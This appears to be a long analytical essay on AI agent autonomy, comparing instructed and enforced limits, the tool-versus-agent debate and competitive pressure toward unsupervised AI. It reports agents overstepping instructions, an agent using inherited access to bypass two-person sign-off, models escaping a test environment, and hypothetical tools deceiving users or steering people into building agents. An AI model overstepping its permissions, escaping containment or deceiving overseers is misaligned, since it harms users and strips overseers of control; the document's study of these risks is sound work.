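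A limit on an agent can be instructed, meaning it is written in the prompt, or enforced, meaning the software or the account restricts what the agent can do. Much of the disagreement about whether agents respect their limits comes from confusing the two.

Written instructions can work very well. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit rule about when to act and when to ask, their balanced accuracy was between 97% and 100%. Qu and colleagues ran 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overeager actions from 0% to 17.1% in Claude Code with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set of scenarios, which varied several other features at once, so its usual size is uncertain. But an instruction helps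 only if it covers the case that arises and is still in the prompt when it does. Users seldom list everything an agent should leave alone, and Yue found that the software can lose what they do list.

Even so, people who have had trouble with an agent often respond by changing its instructions. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants how they would prevent each failure in future, this was the most common answer, at 36%. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions than those who had experienced one.

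They may have practical reasons, because enforced limits are inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. The easy alternative is a setting that turns off every permission prompt. Permissions are also imprecise. An email account can block all deletion, but it can't let an AI delete junk while stopping it from deleting anything the user would miss.

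Controls on an agent's autonomy can also have gaps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents, including one at Amazon in 2025. A company agent named Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about thirteen hours. By contrast, the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 had to find unknown software flaws.

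A classifier that reviews each action falls between the two kinds of limit. Like a permission, it can block a tool call without the acting model's cooperation, but it relies on judgement and so makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that when someone in its offices asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier caught the mismatch. In the trial with paid testers, the same kind of classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

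### What kind of choice it is

This evidence gives some support to the view that autonomy is a design choice. Settings make a large difference, since the same model overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Wang and colleagues found 12 types of failure in the incidents they studied, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. They similarly argue that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how people deploy the agent and not only on the model.

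The evidence suggests that autonomy doesn't simply stay at the level a designer picks. In Claude Code, the level often rises through small decisions, such as clicking "don't ask again" on one tiresome command. Each is a real choice, and sensible at the time, but a user can make dozens of them without ever deciding to have an unsupervised agent. Yue, by contrast, made a clear decision, but the agent's behaviour didn't follow it.

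Vendors also set the level of autonomy for users who don't choose one themselves. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anyone who had deliberately set a different default could keep it, but everyone else got a new level of autonomy without asking for it. Given how badly people did in the trial, the change may have made most of those users safer. But as with AutoGen's defaults, one company's decision changed the autonomy of a great many agents at once.

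An administrator can still switch off the automatic mode for a whole organisation. In this evidence, that is the closest anyone comes to setting a level of autonomy that holds, although employees would then go back to clicking through prompts.

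## Whether tools can do what agents do

An organisation whose employees approve permission prompts without reading them could instead stop its AI systems from acting at all. Staff would ask the systems for information or advice and carry out every step themselves. If such a tool AI were nearly as useful as an agent, organisations would lose little by withholding autonomy, and a law requiring them to do so would meet little resistance.

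The best-known case for tools is Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which argued that a charity working to make future AI agents safe had neglected a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky argued that nothing would lead the program to trick anyone, because it is not built to maximise any single quantity.

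His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent program first calculates which action would best achieve a goal, and only then executes it.
2. Where those steps are separate, programmers can replace "execute the action" with "display the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives".
3. A program that only displays its conclusions has no motive to deceive its user.
4. So a highly intelligent system could be extremely useful as a tool and far safer than an agent.

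*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with a request to prevent human suffering. An AI system might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent could carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and a person would presumably choose the second.

Premise 1 fits current systems surprisingly well. Karnofsky imagined a program that lists possible actions and scores each one. Nobody can find such a list in a trained model's weights, but a model only outputs text, so the scaffolding can always show a tool call to a person instead of running it. Claude Code does this whenever it asks for permission, which corresponds to Karnofsky's "display" step.

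The premise helps less with work that takes many steps. Karnofsky's tool calculates from a fixed set of data, whereas a coding agent has to run the tests before it can determine which file to edit. A tool could display a plan for every contingency, but if a job has ten steps and each can turn out in three ways, the plan has to cover 3^10, or 59,049, sequences of results. In practice the tool would still work in a loop, with a person carrying out each step and reporting the result before the tool displayed the next one.

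Anyone who finds that tedious can write a program to take the person's place. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed this by email a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn such a tool into an agent by adding a main loop that uses its predictions to pursue a goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely", but he doubted that people would want to. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Nothing in his design would stop someone who wanted to build an agent anyway. In 2012 he considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and he proposed security measures to stop them.

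### Choosing what to display

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the charity that Karnofsky was reviewing, disputed premise 3 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool explaining a complicated plan must choose among many possible explanations, so its programmers need a standard for what makes an explanation good. He considered several standards and found a flaw in each.

- If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs are, the tool can score well by making its own forecast come true. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might report that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies, the disease is gone, and the cure cost nothing.
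- If the standard is how good the final result is, the tool may tell the user something false because believing it leads to that result.
- If the standard is how happy the user is, the tool has a reason to recommend drugs.

He added that people can't check many of the answers they most want. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A biologist who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer cure may have no way to confirm that the resulting protein will fold as promised.

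Karnofsky can reply that Google Maps shows the best-scoring route in a fixed format and doesn't choose its display by predicting how the driver will respond. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to a system that selects explanations for their effect on people. Modern chatbots are closer to such a system than Google Maps is, because developers train them partly on people's ratings, which depend on how an answer strikes the reader. A chatbot without tools may therefore still have learned to please or persuade. It can do less damage than an agent with the same habit, because someone has to act on what it tells them.

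### What a human step costs

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the most thorough case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

The usefulness argument is that people want results and accept advice as a substitute. Nobody wants good directions for their own sake, Gwern observes. They want to be at their destination without having to drive. A person who stands between the advice and the result also limits how fast the work can go. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, then no improvement to the program can make the whole system more than twice as fast. (Engineers know this as Amdahl's law.)

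Suppose an agent takes *a* seconds over each step and a person takes *h* seconds to approve it. Removing the approval makes the work 1 + *h*/*a* times as fast. If *h* stays fixed, this speedup grows without limit as *a* approaches zero.

| Agent's time per step | Approval | Average time per step | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds, every step | 40 seconds | 4-fold |
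| 1 second | 30 seconds, every step | 31 seconds | 31-fold |
| 1 second | 30 seconds, 8 steps in 1,000 | 1.24 seconds | 1.24-fold |

In the first two rows the agent becomes ten times faster, but when a user approves every step, the time per step falls only from 40 seconds to 31. Almost all the benefit goes to users who have stopped approving steps. This is why pressure to remove human approval grows as systems improve, even if people were content with it at first.

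Letting the agent work on other jobs while it waits doesn't solve the problem. A person who spends 30 seconds on each approval can review 120 steps an hour, while an agent that takes one second per step can propose 3,600. Thirty people would have to review full-time to keep up with it. Fewer people would have to read faster, and the trial in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands suggests that they would let dangerous steps through.

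The last row assumes that people approve only irreversible actions, which occur at the rate Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls. Approval then adds less than a quarter of a second per step on average. Gwern's speed argument is therefore very strong against a pure tool AI but quite weak against an agent that stops only for a short list of dangerous actions. The list is hard to write, because an action that looks harmless when someone writes the list may be harmful in some jobs.

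Gwern also argues that human involvement can make results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs propose moves and picked among the suggestions. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a folder or plan a holiday knows things about the goal that the agent doesn't, so their approval can improve the result even when the agent is better at every step.

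People's preference for software that acts on its own also depends on the job. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software ran as a tool, and Yudkowsky replied that people notice only the software that talks to them. Computers reassign memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval. Yet spreadsheets and word processors still wait for user input after decades of competition. Using a tool instead of an agent has little disadvantage when a person was going to read and judge the product anyway, as with a legal opinion or a second diagnosis. The disadvantage is large when the job consists of hundreds of small steps, each of which depends on the last.

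### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that even if people want only answers, a system that can take actions will give better ones, because it can choose what to look at, how long to think and what to try next.

Suppose a part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within one degree. If it can choose the tests, it can start at 500 and halve the range each time, which takes ten tests. If it has to learn from tests at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand. Gwern cites the more general result that, for a permitted error of ε, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

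Similar gains appear when neural networks are trained and run. Networks improve when they can focus on the relevant parts of an input, or spend more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and went from professional strength to well beyond any human. A robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements might never see a successful grip, while one that tries out movements itself can build on its near misses.

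These examples establish that choosing matters, but they don't all involve the kind of action that people worry about. "Action" in Gwern's sense covers at least three different things:

- Choices within a calculation, such as which words in a document to give most weight. These change nothing outside the computer, and a tool AI can make as many as it likes.
- Trial and error in a simulation, such as AlphaGo's games against itself. The developer can do this before release and then offer the result as a tool.
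- Actions in the outside world, such as running an experiment, testing a web page on real visitors or writing to a stranger for information.

Only the last of these conflicts with being a tool, and a person can often carry out the action instead. If ten temperature tests are needed, the tool can suggest each one and a person can run it, which yields the same information. Much of the argument about intelligence is therefore an argument about speed. The exception is when a system needs a great many real-world trials and no simulation is good enough. Gwern's example is YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video that someone would watch to a reinforcement learning method that accounted for later effects. One of YouTube's engineers called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, though getting viewers to watch more is not quite the same as giving better answers.

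Systems that look things up fall between tools and agents. A research system that searches the web for half an hour and returns a report is a tool in the sense that people take every action that follows. The DRCF would still count it as an agent because it works in a loop. It provides much of the benefit that Gwern describes with far less access than a coding agent needs. Karnofsky allowed for something like this when he suggested that a tool might have a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. He added that programmers could drop particular steps of human review once experience showed they were unnecessary. That is sensible, but dropping these steps also gradually turns a tool into an agent.

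### The superset proof

Gwern gives a "trivial proof" that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, and then it behaves like a tool. So it can always match a tool, and it can do better when acting helps.

Let T be the set of all ways of behaving that involve only giving information, and let A be the set that also includes taking actions. Since A contains everything in T, the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of T by any measure of "good". But this compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and nobody can deploy the best possible agent.

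Gwern acknowledges part of the gap. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it will be used long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Agents often don't learn this restraint in training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped their instructions in about a fifth of runs, although in every case they could have done the permitted part and stopped.

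The proof also doesn't account for how bad the failures are. Suppose a tool is worth 10 units per job. An agent is worth 15, but in one job in a thousand it causes damage of 10,000. That damage averages 10 per job, which reduces the agent's value to 5. An ideal agent would recognise the dangerous job and hold back, so the proof holds for an ideal agent. A real one would have to recognise about half of the dangerous jobs to match the tool. If the damage is a death or the collapse of a company, for example, an average may be the wrong measure.

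It is also easier to verify what a tool can't do than what an agent won't do. A buyer can confirm that a tool won't delete a database by checking that it has no access to one, but an agent with access needs testing and monitoring, and some doubt will remain. Other people can also exploit an agent's extra options. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page gains very little if the system reading the page can only summarise it, and much more if the system can send email.

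So the proof supports a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws. It shows that tools have no deep advantage that will keep them ahead however good agents get, but it gives no reason to prefer an agent today for a job where restraint is hard to learn and mistakes are serious.

### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that the distinction could break down even if a tool only ever gave advice.

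1. A person asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available.
2. The AI is itself one of those resources, and probably the most effective one.
3. The best plans make full use of the most effective resources.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

Armstrong presented this as a "somewhat weaker argument". Without openly recommending an agent, the plan might involve copying the software into another system, or ensuring that people keep consulting the tool and following its advice, which would make the tool an agent indirectly.

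One commenter on the post objected that tools are passive by default. If someone tells a tool to do a particular thing and stop, creating an agent that carries on would disobey the instruction to stop. A defender replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the suggesting, so the tool can stop on time and still leave behind a plan for building an agent. Another critic complained that the argument concerned vague hypothetical systems and never defined the point at which a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong's side conceded that the argument had been shown to work only in a toy setting, and that the real question was how far that setting generalises.

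Premise 4 also doesn't support the word "want" in the title. Google Maps can rank the motorway first without wanting the driver to take it. Similarly, a tool can rank "use me as an agent" first and leave the decision to its user, who can refuse. The argument becomes alarming only if the tool also hides what its plan involves, so it depends on Yudkowsky's objection about honest display.

The indirect version is more realistic. Gwern calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent" because so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic it reports on. Its owner presumably also adjusts the product to increase its use. On this view, the drivers act, and the goal comes from the company's measure of success. The term "agent" fits the company and its software together better than it fits the route calculation, which has no goal of its own. Still, removing a system's ability to act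 won't remove its influence if people follow its advice automatically.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked, more practically, how anyone can stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. Armstrong's argument assumes a very intelligent tool, but this gradual change requires only users like those in Anthropic's data, who each told Claude Code to stop asking about one more command.

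### The forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gave a different answer to Gwern in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* in May 2023. A person driving a forklift can lift more than the strongest athlete, but the forklift has no plans for the load. Barak suggested that a language model similarly adds intelligence to whatever person or program uses it.

Barak's main evidence was how developers spent their computing power. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation used to train a system like GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next token in existing text, and only the small remainder into making it a useful chatbot. He argued that most of the training had to be prediction, because a model can take trillions of training steps on stored text, but not if it has to act in the world and wait for a reward each time. If intelligence depends on computation, he concluded, then most of it must come from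 prediction, which involves no agency.

This is a good reply to the claim that only agents can become intelligent, but Barak didn't use it to argue that tools would be enough. He accepted that agents have their uses, that people would build them on top of models like GPT, and that restricting AI to tools might sacrifice some economic benefits. A critic in the comments said that a text predictor "can very easily be turned into an agent", citing AutoGPT and the competitive pressure to build such systems. Barak didn't dispute this. On his view, nothing prevents someone from running a model in a loop, and anyone can use the model, including another AI system.

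The 99.9% estimate is also out of date, because developers now put far more effort into reinforcement learning on long tasks. Even in 2023, the share of computation was a doubtful measure of what each stage of training contributed. A small amount of training can determine what a model does with its intelligence, even if it adds very little intelligence. Qwen 2 showed this when brief retraining reversed its answers about Taiwan.

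### Scientist AI

The most developed current design for a capable system without agency comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that dangerous agency rests on three "pillars": affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and its only actions are to calculate and report probabilities.

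Scientist AI differs from a chatbot in its training as well as in its permissions. A language model that learns to imitate people may also learn to imitate their drives, such as self-preservation, and training on people's ratings rewards it for affecting the raters. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a process meant to avoid both problems:

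1. Software relabels the training text to separate claims from facts. "The product is safe" becomes "the company stated on this date that the product is safe". Only things like direct measurements and proofs go in as facts.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all this evidence. It can propose intermediate explanations and check how probable each one is.
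3. Ordinary code, which people can read, decides what to do with the estimate. If answering would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent, the code withholds the answer.

For the last step, suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system doesn't answer and 1 in 1,000 if it does. Answering raises the odds of harm about tenfold, which raises their natural logarithm by 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would refuse.

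The central requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. If a published election forecast changes the result, the Predictor may learn to account for that change, but training must not reward it for causing the change. One of the paper's examples is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where a forecast of "up" makes a rise more likely. An agent could use its forecasts to steer the number to 7 and keep it there. A Predictor that meets the requirement has to treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 7 comes with an equal pull towards −7, and from some starting points it can't steer the number to 7. The paper acknowledges that this protection has gaps. For example, a Predictor could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

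The main theorem says that, at any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the evidence about equally well. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Those numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training has no signal that favours them. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. The first stage of the process is also still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

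Scientist AI partly answers Gwern's intelligence argument. The Predictor can choose its own line of reasoning, and it can help people design experiments by predicting what the experiments would reveal. People can then add the results to the data for a later training run. This is slower than letting a system run experiments and learn as it goes, and the Predictor may be less capable than such a system for the same money.

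Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a user could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. They proposed using a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers, but added that such risks also require laws and treaties. The 2026 theorem covers goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around it.

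The Scientist AI plan includes some of those agents. *Superintelligent Agents* proposes Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do, and *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. This guardrail would make agents safer without reducing their autonomy. It would be like the classifier in Claude Code, but with much stronger reason to trust its honesty.

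### Leaving out one ingredient

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, also campaign for tool AI, but they mean something broader than Karnofsky did. They think the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Companies could still build systems that lack at least one of the three. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and so is a driverless car, even though it acts autonomously. Bengio and colleagues credit Tegmark as one source for their three pillars, and likewise hold that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control.

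The three ingredients aren't equally hard to restore. A user can add autonomy to a system that lacks it with a short program, such as the 100-line mini-SWE-agent. Running a narrow system in a loop doesn't make it general, so a protein program that runs all night still can't handle email. Narrowness is therefore much harder to undo than passivity, at least until someone connects the narrow program to a general model. But a narrow system can't do most of the jobs that people buy general ones for. For a system that is both general and highly intelligent, the programme has to rely on rules about who may build it and how they may use it.

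### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky said in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, when much of the writing on AI risk assumed that a general intelligence would have goals from the start. He was largely right about the first capable language models, which only answered questions, but wrong about what would follow. Connecting a model to the world was easy and tempting, and programmers had done it with Auto-GPT within weeks of GPT-4's release. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Karnofsky had also told Tallinn that a general intelligence couldn't learn by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the real world. Developers have since found that models can learn a lot from thousands of practice tasks with automatic graders.

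Gwern's essay predicted the move from tools to agents better than it predicted how that move would happen. It argued that a tool learning from a fixed set of data can't bootstrap its own improvement, but text prediction took models much further than that suggests. Gwern later added that the worry about agent-like planning inside tools had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on text, imitated agents so well. Developers then added reinforcement learning on long tasks, consistent with the essay's argument, and the resulting models were far better agents. The forecast that human approval would become a formality also seems right, since Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests.

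Armstrong's route from tool to agent, in which a superintelligent adviser uses a cunning plan to persuade people to build agents, has mattered least so far. People have built agents on purpose without such persuasion, using programs very close to the main loop that Tallinn described in 2011.

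## Whether competition forces autonomy on everyone

Claude Code's users often stopped approving commands because the prompts were tedious. A company may stop for a different reason, which is that a competitor has already done so. If firms that keep people in charge of their AI systems lose out to firms that don't, it hardly matters that each of them is free to choose. The argument goes like this:

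1. An AI system that acts alone does some jobs faster or more cheaply than one that waits for people.
2. Among many rivals, at least one will let its systems act alone.
3. The others then lose customers, money or security to that rival.
4. Those that lose enough either copy the rival or disappear.
5. So nobody can abstain for long.

This is the claim that autonomy is inevitable in practice.

Step 1 is right for many jobs, although a firm loses far less speed if its staff approve only the rare irreversible actions rather than every action. Step 2 is close to certain in any industry with many firms. Most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4.

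### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and carries society along. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject it. When they study how a machine came about, they find that people argued and made decisions that nothing forced on them. One of their sayings is that technology "merely opens a door", meaning that it gives people an option without compelling them to take it.

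Allan Dafoe studied this dispute as an academic before he became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology may only open the door, but "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that a group can ignore a new technology until someone else gains an advantage from it, and then has to adopt it or lose its resources to those who have.

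Dafoe's test case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years. By his account, the country had guns and cannon at the start, but the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and in time people forgot how to make them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and gave the Japanese white flags to wave if they wanted him to stop. When asked if he would bring his ships again the following year, he said he would bring more. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

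The story clearly illustrates steps 3 and 4. But Japan's refusal lasted roughly two centuries, which counts against the argument that nobody can abstain for long. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan was an island, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had to keep up with its neighbours. How long an abstainer can hold out depends on how easily its rivals can reach it. An online shop's competitors can reach its customers in seconds, while a hospital that keeps doctors in charge of prescriptions has few competitors within driving distance, and they usually have to follow the same rules.

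Most cases are also less clear than Japan, because firms and governments imagine what a rival would do to them and change course before it happens. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers find out that a wing is bad without crashing an aeroplane. Such anticipation makes the theory hard to test because, as Dafoe acknowledges, someone can always say that an ideology of competition drove the decision and not competition itself. For AI, the difference matters because publishing better figures might slow down executives who grant autonomy in the mistaken belief that their rivals are profiting from it, but would speed them up if that belief were correct.

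Dafoe also noticed that researchers' conclusions tend to follow from their methods, with those who study single decisions finding choices and those who study centuries finding patterns that nobody chose. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown rocks, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water rises when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern without being able to explain how the Moon causes it.

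AI autonomy looks like a design choice to someone watching one deployer set permissions, while someone watching an industry for ten years may see a trend. Both can be right, but they will give different advice, because persuading one firm to be careful achieves little if its customers go elsewhere, whereas a rule for the whole industry changes what every firm stands to gain.

Competitive pressure also varies over time. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although politicians can still win arguments by warning that the country is falling behind an adversary. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being attacked or coerced, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. If so, a law limiting AI autonomy may not survive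 a period of intense competition, even if it lasted through a calmer one.

### Firms and states that keep people in charge

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They worry that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at deciding where to invest, which suppliers to use and how to allocate resources. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might go out of business. States would face the same pressure from each other in defence and economic planning. They predict that people who resist this pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

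Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons why the pressure could reinforce itself. Employing people means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and meeting safety standards. AI systems carry few equivalent costs, so the law favours replacing people. Firms that expect to automate a job stop training people to do it. A bank that has hired no junior analysts for five years, for example, can't easily go back to having analysts check its system's decisions. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would restrain them.

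Much depends on what "strict" means. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with most of this picture in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). But they accept that if a person has to approve every action, the approval will usually either become a formality or lose out to a less safe alternative. They think firms have less burdensome ways to keep control, such as audits, monitoring, giving a system only the access it needs, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. A firm that used these methods might lose very little speed.

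In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because AI systems may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee closely. They explain why competition would push firms to give AI more autonomy, but they don't estimate how big a disadvantage a cautious firm would face or how soon it would go out of business.

The process might also stop before it is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that both assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But people who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike for a while, and they might interrupt the process. Kulveit and colleagues think people may fail to coordinate in time, since a government that protects workers from the market also makes them more dependent on the government.

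### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to measure how much an economy would gain from autonomy. Sytsma, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, it can replace them and make copies of itself. Their output is

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

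Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many workers each agent is worth. Sytsma set α, which determines how much capital contributes, at 0.35. If agents suddenly doubled the effective workforce, output would therefore rise by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%.

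Research raises A in both worlds. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, and the number of researchers still depends on the population. In Agent World, AI agents do research too, and their number grows with spending on computers. Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with different ones.

| | No new AI | Tool World | Agent World |
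|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points per year faster than Tool World (median 2.6). By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World did slightly better because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

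The average of 3.6 is much higher than the result of a typical run because a few runs grew explosively, and compounding magnifies their lead. An extra 3.8 points a year for 20 years compounds to 1.038^20, or about 2.1, and the median advantage of 2.6 points compounds to about 1.7. If one run had no advantage and another had an advantage of 7.6 points, their average advantage would also be 3.8 points, but the economies would end up 1 and 4.3 times as large, for an average of about 2.7. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World finished several orders of magnitude ahead.

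Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap comes from his assumptions. He calls the result "unsurprising", since by definition the human population limits Tool World but not Agent World. He also assumes that people have solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), that workers change jobs without friction, and that an agent is never less productive than an average person. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence about it.

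The two worlds also differ in capability, as well as in who approves what. Tool World has narrow systems that assist people, while Agent World has general ones that can do anyone's job. Neither has general agents that stop for approval before each irreversible action. The 3.8-point difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of human approval. An economist would have to compare the same agents with and without approval to measure that effect, which might be small.

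The model also leaves out competition. It follows one economy at a time, so it can't show a bold country displacing a cautious one. In most runs Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull ahead, and an economy that sticks to tools keeps growing at about 2% a year. Many countries would be content with that if they didn't fear what a much richer rival might do.

But the pressure could arrive suddenly. Agent World gained little when agents made up less than a quarter of its researchers, but its growth advantage in 2045 was more than 15 percentage points a year when they made up over 90%. If that is even roughly right, a government that found it easy to abstain in 2030 might find it extremely hard by 2042.

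Sytsma also calculated that a planner would prefer Tool World if its other benefits, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold, since avoiding a catastrophe could easily be worth more. That seems right for a planner who cares about everyone, but a company keeps most of the profit from autonomy and would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe.

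### A game for two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether to run its AI systems with or without human supervision. The invented figures below are yearly profits in millions, with firm A's first.

| | B supervises | B goes autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **A supervises** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **A goes autonomous** | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

If firm B supervises its AI, firm A earns 14 by going autonomous and 10 by supervising. If B goes autonomous, A earns 8 by doing the same and 5 by supervising. So A earns more with autonomy whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Each firm freely and sensibly chooses autonomy and earns 8, although both would have earned 10 if they had kept their supervisors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

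Suppose a regulator charges any firm a penalty for going autonomous. Without the penalty, a firm gains 4 by switching to autonomy when its rival supervises, and 3 when its rival doesn't. With a penalty above 4, each firm does better by supervising whatever its rival does, so both supervise, earn 10 and never pay the penalty.

A penalty that is slightly too small will tend to deter only one of the two firms. At 3.5, a firm still gains by going autonomous alone, earning 10.5 instead of 10, but it loses by following a rival that has already done so, earning 4.5 instead of 5. The firm that stays supervised then earns 5 while its rival earns 10.5. The fine has to be larger if offenders are not always caught. If inspectors catch one in five, it has to be more than 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 4.

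Firms can sometimes escape the trap without a regulator, because they compete year after year. Suppose two firms each supervise their AI systems until one of them stops, after which both switch to autonomous systems permanently. The firm that stops first gains an extra 4 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year. Continuing to supervise is worthwhile if a firm values next year's profit at least two-thirds as much as this year's. But each firm would have to see how much autonomy its rival's systems had, which outsiders seldom can, and the arrangement may not hold if there are fifty firms instead of two.

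The penalty fails when the regulator can't impose it on one of the players. Suppose A faces a penalty of 5 and B, which operates from another country, faces none. B goes autonomous. A would now earn 5 by supervising or 3 by going autonomous and paying the penalty, so it supervises, while B earns 14. A's 5 is its worst result in the original table, which gives it good reason to ask its government to drop the rule. If B needs A's home market, though, the government could bring B under the rule by requiring supervision of everything sold there.

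### Whether careless firms win

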